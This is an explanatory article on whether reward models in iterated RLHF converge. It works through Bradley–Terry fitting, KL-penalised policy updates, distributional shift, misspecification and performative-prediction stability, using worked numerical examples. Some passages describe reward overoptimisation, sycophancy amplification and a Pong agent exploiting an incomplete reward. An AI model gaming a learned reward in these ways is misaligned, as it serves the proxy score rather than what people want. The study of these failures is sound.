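# Convergence of reward models trained on feedback about a model's own outputs

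## What is the training loop, and why does the reward model's data keep changing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of chat assistants apply it to a language model that has already learned to continue text, to make it more likely to give answers that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained this way.

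Training produces far more outputs than people can judge, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and scores the outputs instead. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The outputs that people judge usually come from the policy itself or from an earlier version of it. A new reward model changes the policy, which then produces different responses, and these become the data for the next reward model. Questions about the loop's convergence concern whether it settles, how fast, and on what.

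### One pass through the loop

Developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the policy, and a rater picks the better one. Some set-ups show raters more responses at a time, such as the four used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). An optimiser fits the reward model to many such comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher.

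Fitting needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts one point of reward into about 174 Elo points. When the gap is large, the formula predicts near-certain choices, but real raters still make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement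 Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) accounts for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

The optimiser then minimises the log loss, which for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. A reward gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 if it favours the response the rater chose and 1.31 if it favours the other. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted probabilities approach the frequencies with which raters choose each response. But the loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so a kind of response that the policy seldom writes contributes little to it, however wrong its score is.

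Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the predictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts, and developers have to fix their level by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1. Fixing the mean is harmless, but fixing the variance is slightly less so, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines the scale of the rewards, and changing that scale changes how strongly the policy responds to them.

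### What the policy update does

A policy that simply maximised the learned score would soon leave the kind of text on which the reward model learned anything. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for a response y to a prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty: besides keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, it preserves variety, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on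 topic.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate from earlier work:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

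Suppose a prompt asks how compound interest works. The reference policy answers with a bare definition 90% of the time and a worked example 10% of the time, and raters prefer the worked example by a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the worked example by 2.7, which raises its share from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.25, it multiplies the odds by about 55, which raises the share to 86%.

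Real training only approximates this formula. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with it on a task where they knew the reward. After two million training episodes the policies fell significantly short, though longer training closed most of the gap. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. With a weight that small, the formula describes a policy far from any that training reaches, so the amount of training effectively limits how far the policy moves.

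Rearranging the solution to isolate the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the log loss and fitted the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trained policy still defines a reward, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that this "implicit reward model" can score responses. Repeating DPO on fresh samples from the updated policy therefore runs the same loop without a separate reward network.

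### Frozen, in rounds, or all at once

How much the loop matters depends on how often developers train the reward model on new outputs. They can fit it once and freeze it, refit it in rounds with a fresh batch of outputs and judgements each time, or train it alongside the policy, with new judgements arriving throughout.

The continuous version came first, in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using raters who compared video clips one or two seconds long. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned from the reward model's current estimates, people compared clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. On Pong, the early clips taught the reward model only part of what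 the game rewards, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to language, with GPT-2 as the policy. They tried it both with the reward model frozen and with it updated almost continuously. For the nearly continuous version, they fitted the reward model before training the policy and refitted it 19 times during training, each time on every label collected so far. Three quarters of the labels due during training had to be collected by the halfway point. Fresh labels made no visible difference for continuing a story in a given style. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels in 64% of cases according to the paper's results and 71% according to its introduction. Ziegler and colleagues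 still recommended collecting labels in batches, because a bug in any part of the nearly continuous system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's answers.

In each round, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and used the new and old comparisons together to train new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. They also had 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and 52,000 from a version that generated several answers (usually 16) and used an early reward model to choose among them. They called the procedure "online", although it retrains a new model in each round; Ziegler and colleagues had used the same word for their nearly continuous scheme.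 *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as synonyms, and notes that repeating the cycle is expensive and slow.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that state-of-the-art pipelines have since shifted to training in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, list the choices this leaves open: whether to train the reward model on the latest comparisons alone, on all of them or on a sample; whether to use the newest reward model or combine it with its predecessors; and whether to start each policy from the previous one or from the original. Rounds are also used outside text. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds with agents that people told to build towers out of objects,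 with the second reward model trained on data from both rounds.

Developers also have to decide how long to train the policy before collecting new labels. According to Casper and colleagues, collecting them too soon wastes information in the existing labels, but waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Rounds are the easiest schedule to analyze mathematically. If each model trains nearly to completion before the other is updated, a round can be treated as a single operation that takes in one reward model and returns another. Convergence then depends on what happens when that operation is repeated. Continuous training is harder to analyze because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, lists this changing reward as a caveat, and Christiano and colleagues took it into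 account when choosing their reinforcement learning algorithms.

### How the policy reshapes the data

Casper and colleagues call the change in the reward model's data "auto-induced distributional shift". The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where it means any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender whose choices drive some readers away, which changes who is left to click. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be good or bad. A collision alarm that works causes a good one by making collisions rarer in its own data.

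In RLHF, the reward model's data changes because the policy that produces the outputs changes. Casper and colleagues explain that features the reward model rates too highly become more common in the outputs that people judge, while features it rates too low disappear. Errors can then build up, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives.

The compound-interest prompt illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the first dataset contains only four pairs that compare a worked example with a bare definition, and by bad luck raters choose the definition in three of them. (If their true preference for the worked example is 73%, this happens about 6% of the time.) A reward model with a separate score for each style then scores the worked example 1.1 below the definition, when it should be 1 above. With β = 0.25, the exact policy update raises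 the odds against a worked example from 9:1 to 729:1. Under the reference policy, 180 of every 1,000 sampled pairs would contain one response of each style. Under the new policy, fewer than 3 do. The other 997 pairs, nearly all of them two definitions, provide no information about which style people prefer. A larger β reduces this loss of information. With β = 1, the same mistake leaves about 69 informative pairs per 1,000.

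The example is exaggerated, because a neural reward model shares what it learns across prompts, and labels on mortgages or algebra might well correct its score for the worked example. But it does show why overrating is easier to correct than underrating. An overrated response becomes frequent, so raters have many chances to mark it down as long as a better response still appears beside it, whereas they may never see an underrated response again.

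The same mechanism is also the reason for collecting new data. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models grew less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of examples there. A policy trained to score highly supplies those examples. But RLHF also tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which worried them, and they partly countered this by deploying several versions of the policy at once.

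The changes described so far affect which responses people see. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of change in inputs covariate shift and distinguish it from concept shift, in which the right label for a given input changes. Concept shift would occur here if exposure to the model changed the raters' standards. In the usual account of the loop, those standards don't change.

### What "converge" can mean

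"Does it converge?" runs several questions together, and a loop can pass on one while failing on another.

For large networks, the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt are a more useful measure of whether the reward model has settled than its parameters. Ziegler and colleagues restarted their reward model with a random final layer at every refit, so its weights could change even if it judged responses the same way. In theoretical work, where the reward may have only one or two parameters, the parameters and the reward differences often settle together.

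The policy may settle at a different time from the reward model. With a fixed reference policy, a fixed β and an exact update, the reward differences completely determine the policy, but how strongly it responds to a change in them varies widely. If the fitted gap in the example above fell further, from −1.1 to −2, the share of worked examples would drop from 0.14% to 0.004%, and no reader of the outputs would notice. With β = 0.01, however, a change of only 0.05 in a reward gap multiplies the odds between two responses by about 150. Gauthier and colleagues mention that practical algorithms may instead apply the penalty against the previous round's policy, so that the reference changes each round. The exponential factors then accumulate, and after k rounds with an unchanging reward, the exact solution is the same as with a penalty of β/k against the original reference. The policy therefore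 keeps drifting towards the highest-scoring responses after the reward model has stopped changing.

Neither kind of settling guarantees that the reward is right. In the example, the score and the policy could both stay stable for many rounds while the reward model has the raters' preference backwards. A reward model may also be unable to represent the raters' preferences at any setting of its parameters, in which case more data of the same kind will not help. Raters' judgments are also noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers in about 63% of cases. A reward model should therefore match the probability that a rater prefers each response, since it cannot predict every choice. If the true gap in reward between two responses is 1, even a perfect reward model picks the rater's choice only 73% of the time.

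A reward model can match people's preferences on some outputs and not on others. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the rater's choice with 74% accuracy on outputs from the starting model, 70% on those picked from several candidates, and 67% on those from the RLHF policies. They attribute the decline to good answers being harder to tell apart, which is plausible, so the falling figures alone do not prove that the reward was getting worse. Stronger evidence comes from crowdworkers' comparisons of snapshots of the policy during training. The resulting ratings did not match the reward model's predictions, and the shift in the outputs accounted for a significant part of the mismatch.

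## What does a reward model learn from one batch of outputs?

Suppose raters compare more and more pairs of outputs from a fixed policy. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the score that would reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, it converges to the same fit for any policy with varied enough outputs. Otherwise, the fit depends on which policy produced the outputs, and the best reward model for the starting policy may be inaccurate on the outputs of the policy trained with it.

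### If the model can represent the true reward

A reward model that can match the raters' choice frequencies on all pairs can minimise the log loss on every pair at once. Sampling outputs from a different policy would change how much each pair counts in the average loss, but the same reward would still minimise it. Maximum likelihood, which here means minimising the log loss, therefore recovers the true reward whichever policy produced the outputs, provided that no other reward fits the sampled pairs equally well.

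That condition concerns coverage. Theoretical work usually assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists numerical features of the prompt and response and θ lists their weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that φ usually comes from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, a comparison gives information only about the weights of features that differ between the two responses.

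Suppose a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of their length and number of worked examples, and in every sampled pair one answer exceeds the other by one unit on both. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. A reward that depends only on length fits the comparisons as well as one that depends only on examples, and the difference matters only once a policy starts to write long answers without examples.

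The Fisher information matrix measures how well a set of comparisons determines each direction. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it for the linear Bradley–Terry model as a sum over comparisons:

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the two responses' features, and p is the probability that raters prefer the first response. With many comparisons, the covariance of the errors in θ is approximately I⁻¹. If the sampled pairs seldom differ along a direction, they add little to I along it, so the error in that direction stays large.

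Suppose that both true weights in the example are 0.5 and that, in 990 of 1,000 pairs, one answer is one unit higher on both features. In the other 10 pairs, one answer is one unit longer and the other has one more example. The standard error is then 0.07 for the sum of the weights and 0.63 for the difference between them. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.07 would take about 78,000 comparisons with the same mix of pairs.

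The factor p(1 − p) gives less weight to comparisons whose result is nearly certain. It is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.007 for a gap of 5, so one even match provides as much information about the gap as 38 comparisons at a gap of 5. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with a large gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Careless raters reduce the information further. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a multiplier for how strongly the reward gap affects a rater's choice, and halving it reduces the maximum information from one label to a quarter. If the multiplier is unknown, a large gap judged carelessly can't be distinguished from a small gap judged with care using the labels alone.

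Evenly matched pairs aren't always the best ones to label, though, because two nearly identical responses are also evenly matched and their d is close to zero. For the weight on a single feature, a label is most informative at a reward gap of about 2.4, where raters choose the better response 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using two datasets and three language models, and rules based on the information matrix performed best.

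Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee with a similar structure. With k features and n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to √(k/n), but in a measure that weights each direction by how much the sampled pairs differ along it. This measure leaves out errors in directions that the pairs don't cover, and those errors can lead to a poor policy. For every sample size, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which always picking the highest-scoring response earns at least 0.1 less expected reward than the best choice. A response that the data hardly cover may get a high score by chance, and a policy that maximises the score will pick it. If the pairs came from a fixed source that covered every direction, this loss would fade as n grew. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that are rare in the data. Under their coverage assumption, the loss then shrinks in proportion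 to √(k/n).

When the model can represent the truth, uneven coverage doesn't require giving rare pairs more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that plain maximum likelihood is as good as any method in this case, up to a constant factor, even if the training and test data come from different distributions. The excess loss on the test data is roughly Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the information matrices per comparison for the training and test distributions.

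In the earlier compound-interest example, a misguided update cut the informative pairs from 180 per 1,000 to fewer than 3. By this formula, a reward model trained on the updated policy's pairs would eventually learn the right reward, but it would need about 66 times as many comparisons as one trained on the reference policy's pairs to do equally well on the reference policy's outputs.

Real data may not cover every direction. Li, Yi and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) that limited variety in prompts usually confines the features to a small part of the space, which makes it impossible to recover θ exactly. They assume the rewards are known rather than fitted to comparisons, but missing directions cause the same problem either way. A policy can still do well if its responses hardly vary along those directions. Li and colleagues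 prove that its shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n if the uncovered part of any response's features also shrinks as the dataset grows.

### If it cannot

A misspecified reward model, one that can't represent the true reward, can reduce errors on some pairs only by making errors on others. The best compromise depends on how often each pair occurs, which depends on the policy.

Suppose the true reward for an answer of t hundred words is 2 − (t − 4)²/8, so raters prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that. The reward model can only multiply t by a constant, so it fits a straight line. If the policy writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often, the best-fitting line rises by 0.5 for every 100 words. If it writes answers of 500, 600 and 700 words equally often, the line falls by 0.5 for every 100 words. The raters have the same standards in both cases, and extra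 comparisons would only make each slope estimate more precise.

A developer would not notice the problem from the short answers, because the rising line's predictions for those pairs are within about three percentage points of the true probabilities. But the line predicts that raters would prefer a 700-word answer to a 100-word one 95% of the time, when they would be evenly split. A reward model with an added t² term would recover the whole curve from either set of answers. Without that term, refitting after the policy moves changes the reward no matter how many labels there are, so the loop can settle only at a stable point, where refitting leaves the reward unchanged.

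A larger network might solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the raters' preferences didn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward then depends on the sampling policy, even if every response has its own score. The fitted scores reproduce each response's average chance of winning against the policy's own outputs, so they change when those outputs change.

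In one example, three raters each rank three responses consistently. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the policy produces all three responses equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If it produces A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, most comparisons between different responses involve A. The best fit then scores C 0.48 above A and B 0.48 below it, so it predicts that raters prefer C to B 72% of the time, although two thirds of them prefer B.

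### Why standard training can miss the best policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this dependence to explain overoptimisation, in which the learned reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. In the setting it considers, developers fit the reward model once, to comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. With unlimited comparisons, this gives the parameters with the lowest loss on those outputs. Once training has changed the policy, the relevant parameters are those with the lowest loss on the new policy's outputs, and the old parameters will generally have a higher loss. Policy updates therefore follow the wrong reward, and the policy may miss the optimum even with unlimited labels and training.

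The argument depends on misspecification. If the reward model could represent the true reward and the data covered every direction, the same parameters would be best for both policies. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally can't represent the human reward, which is reasonable given how complicated human judgement is. But the argument doesn't establish how large the loss is.

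New labels on the current policy's outputs would fix the mismatch, at a price. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons. For responses a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

w = π(a)π(b) / (π₁(a)π₁(b))

where π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one. The raters' choice probabilities cancel out because the raters haven't changed. Pairs that the current policy would produce more often count for more, and the weighted average loss equals, in expectation, the loss on the current policy's outputs. If a policy raises the share of worked examples from 10% to 50%, a pair of two worked examples gets a weight of 25, a mixed pair 2.8 and a pair of two definitions 0.3.

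Large weights make the estimate noisy because a few comparisons dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the excess loss is proportional to the largest weight, W, so keeping the same guarantee takes on the order of W² times as many comparisons. W can be very large for language models. If the new policy makes each of 50 tokens in a response 10% more likely, the response becomes about 117 times as likely, and a pair of such responses has a weight of nearly 14,000.

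### How well the correction works

The first test of the correction used an artificial task with a two-dimensional action and a bumpy reward surface. The reward model had only four hidden units, and the test used the exact weights, with a refit after every 200,000 samples. As expected from the argument, the policy came close to the optimum in three iterations, while standard training stagnated.

The language-model experiments used a gold model, a larger reward model that stands in for human raters. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of outputs from the starting model, and a smaller reward model was trained on these labels. After every 100,000 training samples, the smaller model was refitted to the same labels with new weights. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

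| Task and policy | Starting model | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

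The first row averages three random seeds, and the other rows come from single runs. In the first row, the standard deviations are about two to three points for the trained policies other than the starting model. The method also outperformed standard training when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, reaching 70.4% after two refits compared with 57.0%.

The gains are large, but reweighting probably did not produce most of them. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. They also put a mixture of the old and new policies in the denominator, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. After flattening, no weight can exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely still has a weight of 0.98. Refitting with these weights is therefore close to refitting on the original data. When they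 tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03 without the mixture, the win rate varied between 70% and 74% with no clear trend.

Their method also resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each refit. In a single-seed comparison, standard training scored 59.6%. Changing only the penalty's reference and keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, so most of the improvement from the first refit seems to come from the new reference. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

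The labels also lack the noise of human judgements, because the response the gold model scores higher always wins. No finite Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce deterministic choices, so the reward models in these experiments are misspecified partly because of how the labels are generated.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, reuse old labels without reweighting them. They train the reward model so that its representations of labelled and unlabelled text are hard to tell apart. This raised its accuracy from 62% to 66% when they transferred English preferences to other languages. They didn't apply this method to the shift between successive policies.

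### Would a pairwise preference model avoid the problem?

A preference model takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will choose. It doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent the cycle among A, B and C. Munos and colleagues claim that such a model depends much less on the sampling policy than a reward model does. The log loss for each pair is lowest when the model predicts the true choice frequency, and a flexible enough model can fit each pair independently of the others. They conclude that developers could keep a preference model between rounds and add new data, but would have to train a reward model again.

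The claim holds exactly only if the preference model can represent every choice frequency, the data are unlimited and the policy produces every relevant pair. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model that is approximate or trained on limited data may still depend on the sampling policy. Under the same ideal conditions, a reward model that could represent the true reward would be just as independent of that policy. The preference model's advantage is therefore that it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. A preference model that could use only the difference in length between two answers would reverse its preference between short and long answers, just as the straight line did.

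The extra flexibility may also require more data. For 100 responses to one prompt, a reward model without shared features must estimate 99 reward differences, while an unrestricted preference model must estimate 4,950 pair probabilities. Neural networks share information between pairs, so the difference may be much smaller in practice. Munos and colleagues compare trained policies with one another in their summarisation experiments and caution that the results don't show that either approach is superior.

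## When does repeated retraining settle down?

When a reward model can't represent the true reward, each refit depends on the policy that wrote the outputs, and the new reward then changes the policy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of feedback for predictive models in general and shows when repeated retraining converges. In one example, a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default. A high estimate leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the model influences the data used to train its successor.

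### Stable and optimal models

The theory describes the feedback with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Wolf and colleagues apply it to RLHF. In their version, θ is the reward model's parameters, deploying the model means training a policy on it, and D(θ) is the distribution of the outputs that raters then judge. The map must not change over time, so the same reward model must always lead to the same data. This condition holds if the reference policy is fixed and the policy update is exact. It fails if each policy is penalised against the previous round's policy, because the data then depend on earlier reward models too.

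Each round of retraining sets θ_{t+1} to the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t), the data that θ_t induces. A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged. A model is optimal if its loss on the data it induces is lower than any other model's loss on the data that the other model induces.

The stable model and the model with the lowest loss can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose a visible feature X is +1 or −1, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so the stable value is 0.25, where the predictions match the true probabilities. But the value with the lowest squared loss is 1/3. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds to it.

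"Optimal" refers only to prediction error. A reward model might achieve a low loss by steering the policy towards pairs that are easy to judge, whether or not the responses are good.

### The contraction condition

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. Changing θ by one unit moves D(θ) by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
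- The smoothness L limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or θ moves by one unit. (The paper calls this constant β, which already stands for the KL penalty.)
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction. If γ is positive, the loss rises at least as steeply as a parabola on every side of its minimum.

If

ρ = εL/γ < 1

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) puts the condition in words: the data's sensitivity to the parameters has to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

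To see why, take two models, θ and θ′, and refit each on the data it induces to get G(θ) and G(θ′). The average gradient at G(θ′) is zero on D(θ′). The distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of difference changes the gradient by at most L, so the average gradient at G(θ′) on D(θ) is at most εL‖θ − θ′‖. Since G(θ) is the minimizer on D(θ), strong convexity puts it within εL‖θ − θ′‖/γ of G(θ′). The two refits are therefore at most ρ = εL/γ times as far apart as the original models.

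If θ′ is the stable model, refitting does not change it, so each round multiplies the current model's distance from θ′ by ρ or less. Mathematicians call this linear convergence. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction may take 66 rounds, and with ρ = 0.99 it may take nearly 690.

Low sensitivity also keeps stable models close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Mε/γ, where M is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

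### What fails without each assumption

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however little the data respond to the deployed model. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ puts every data point at y = εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. If θ starts positive, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1, and the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also construct failures for a strongly convex loss that isn't smooth, and for a smooth, strongly convex loss with ρ at or above 1.

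If the data jump when θ changes slightly, no finite ε exists, and there may be no stable model. In another of their examples, θ is a prediction between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so no prediction matches the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Jumps can arise whenever people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which schools offer extra help.

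These failures are worst cases, and a loop can converge without meeting the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrained a credit model while loan applicants altered three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants altered their features slightly, and diverged when they altered them a lot. In a second version, the bank took one gradient step per round instead of fully refitting the model. This also converged for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition that the paper proved guarantees convergence for that method.

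### How the KL penalty sets the sensitivity

In RLHF, the KL penalty largely determines how far the data move when the reward changes. The exact policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If the reward of each response changes by a small amount Δr, the logarithm of the response's probability changes by

(Δr − average Δr)/β

where the average is over the current policy's responses. The subtraction comes from the normalising constant Z. Responses whose reward rises by more than the average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

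Now take any quantity f that can be measured on a response, such as its length. Multiplying each response's change in log-probability by f and averaging over the policy gives

change in the mean of f ≈ Cov(f, Δr)/β

The mean length therefore rises if the reward increases more for long responses than for short ones. For a given current policy, halving β doubles the effect of a small change in the reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the case in which f and Δr are both the reward, and the mean reward then rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the reward's variance. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains that the covariance appears because the policies for different values of β form an exponential family with parameter 1/β.

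For large changes, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that moving from the reference policy to the optimum changes the mean of f by exactly Cov(f, exp(r/β))/Z, where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses.

In the compound-interest example with β = 0.25, a reward gap of 1 gave worked examples a share of 86%. If f is 1 for a worked example and 0 for a bare definition, its mean is that share and its variance is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12. If refitting raises the gap to 1.1, the approximation predicts that the share will rise by 4.9 percentage points, while the actual rise is 4.2 points.

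Sensitivity therefore also depends on how varied the outputs are. If a policy nearly always gives the same answer, its outputs have a small covariance with anything, so a slight change in the reward hardly changes the policy. The covariance formula connects to ε because the earth mover's distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in the mean of f between them, over all functions f that change by at most one unit per unit of distance.

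### A worked example on the number line

Suppose each output is a number y with true reward y − y²/2, which peaks at y = 1. The reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Raters report the exact difference in true reward between two outputs. The reward model is misspecified because it can only be a straight line, r(y) = by. The slope b is fitted by least squares.

For outputs y₁ and y₂, the true difference in reward is

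(y₁ − y₂) × (1 − (y₁ + y₂)/2)

so the line that fits a single pair exactly has a slope of 1 minus the pair's midpoint. If all the pairs come from a normal policy with mean m, the best-fitting slope is 1 − m. The policy update then multiplies the reference density by exp(by/β), which shifts its mean to bs²/β without changing its variance. With κ = s²/β, the next policy's mean is

κ(1 − m)

The table follows the mean when each refit uses only the latest policy's outputs.

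| Policy mean | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| After round 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 6 |
| After round 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | −10 |
| Stable point | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The covariance formula gives the same κ. Raising the slope by Δb changes the reward by Δb × y, and the covariance of y with this change is s²Δb, so the mean moves by κΔb. The next fitted slope then falls by the same amount, which makes the feedback slope −κ. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by κ and reverses its direction. A policy to the left of the stable point produces too steep a line, which moves the next policy too far to the right, where the line is too flat or slopes downwards.

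With κ = 2, a stable point exists at 2/3, but the loop moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. If outputs were limited to the range from −10 to 10, the policy would end up alternating between values near the two ends. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because the loss for a pair of equal outputs has no curvature, but κ plays the same role as ρ and the threshold is again 1.

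The stable point is reasonable because its mean, κ/(1 + κ), is the same as if the policy were trained on the true reward with the same penalty, although training on the true reward would give a smaller variance. But the loop converges only if κ is below 1, which keeps the stable mean below ½. Retraining on the latest data alone can therefore never bring the policy's mean more than halfway from the reference policy to the best output.

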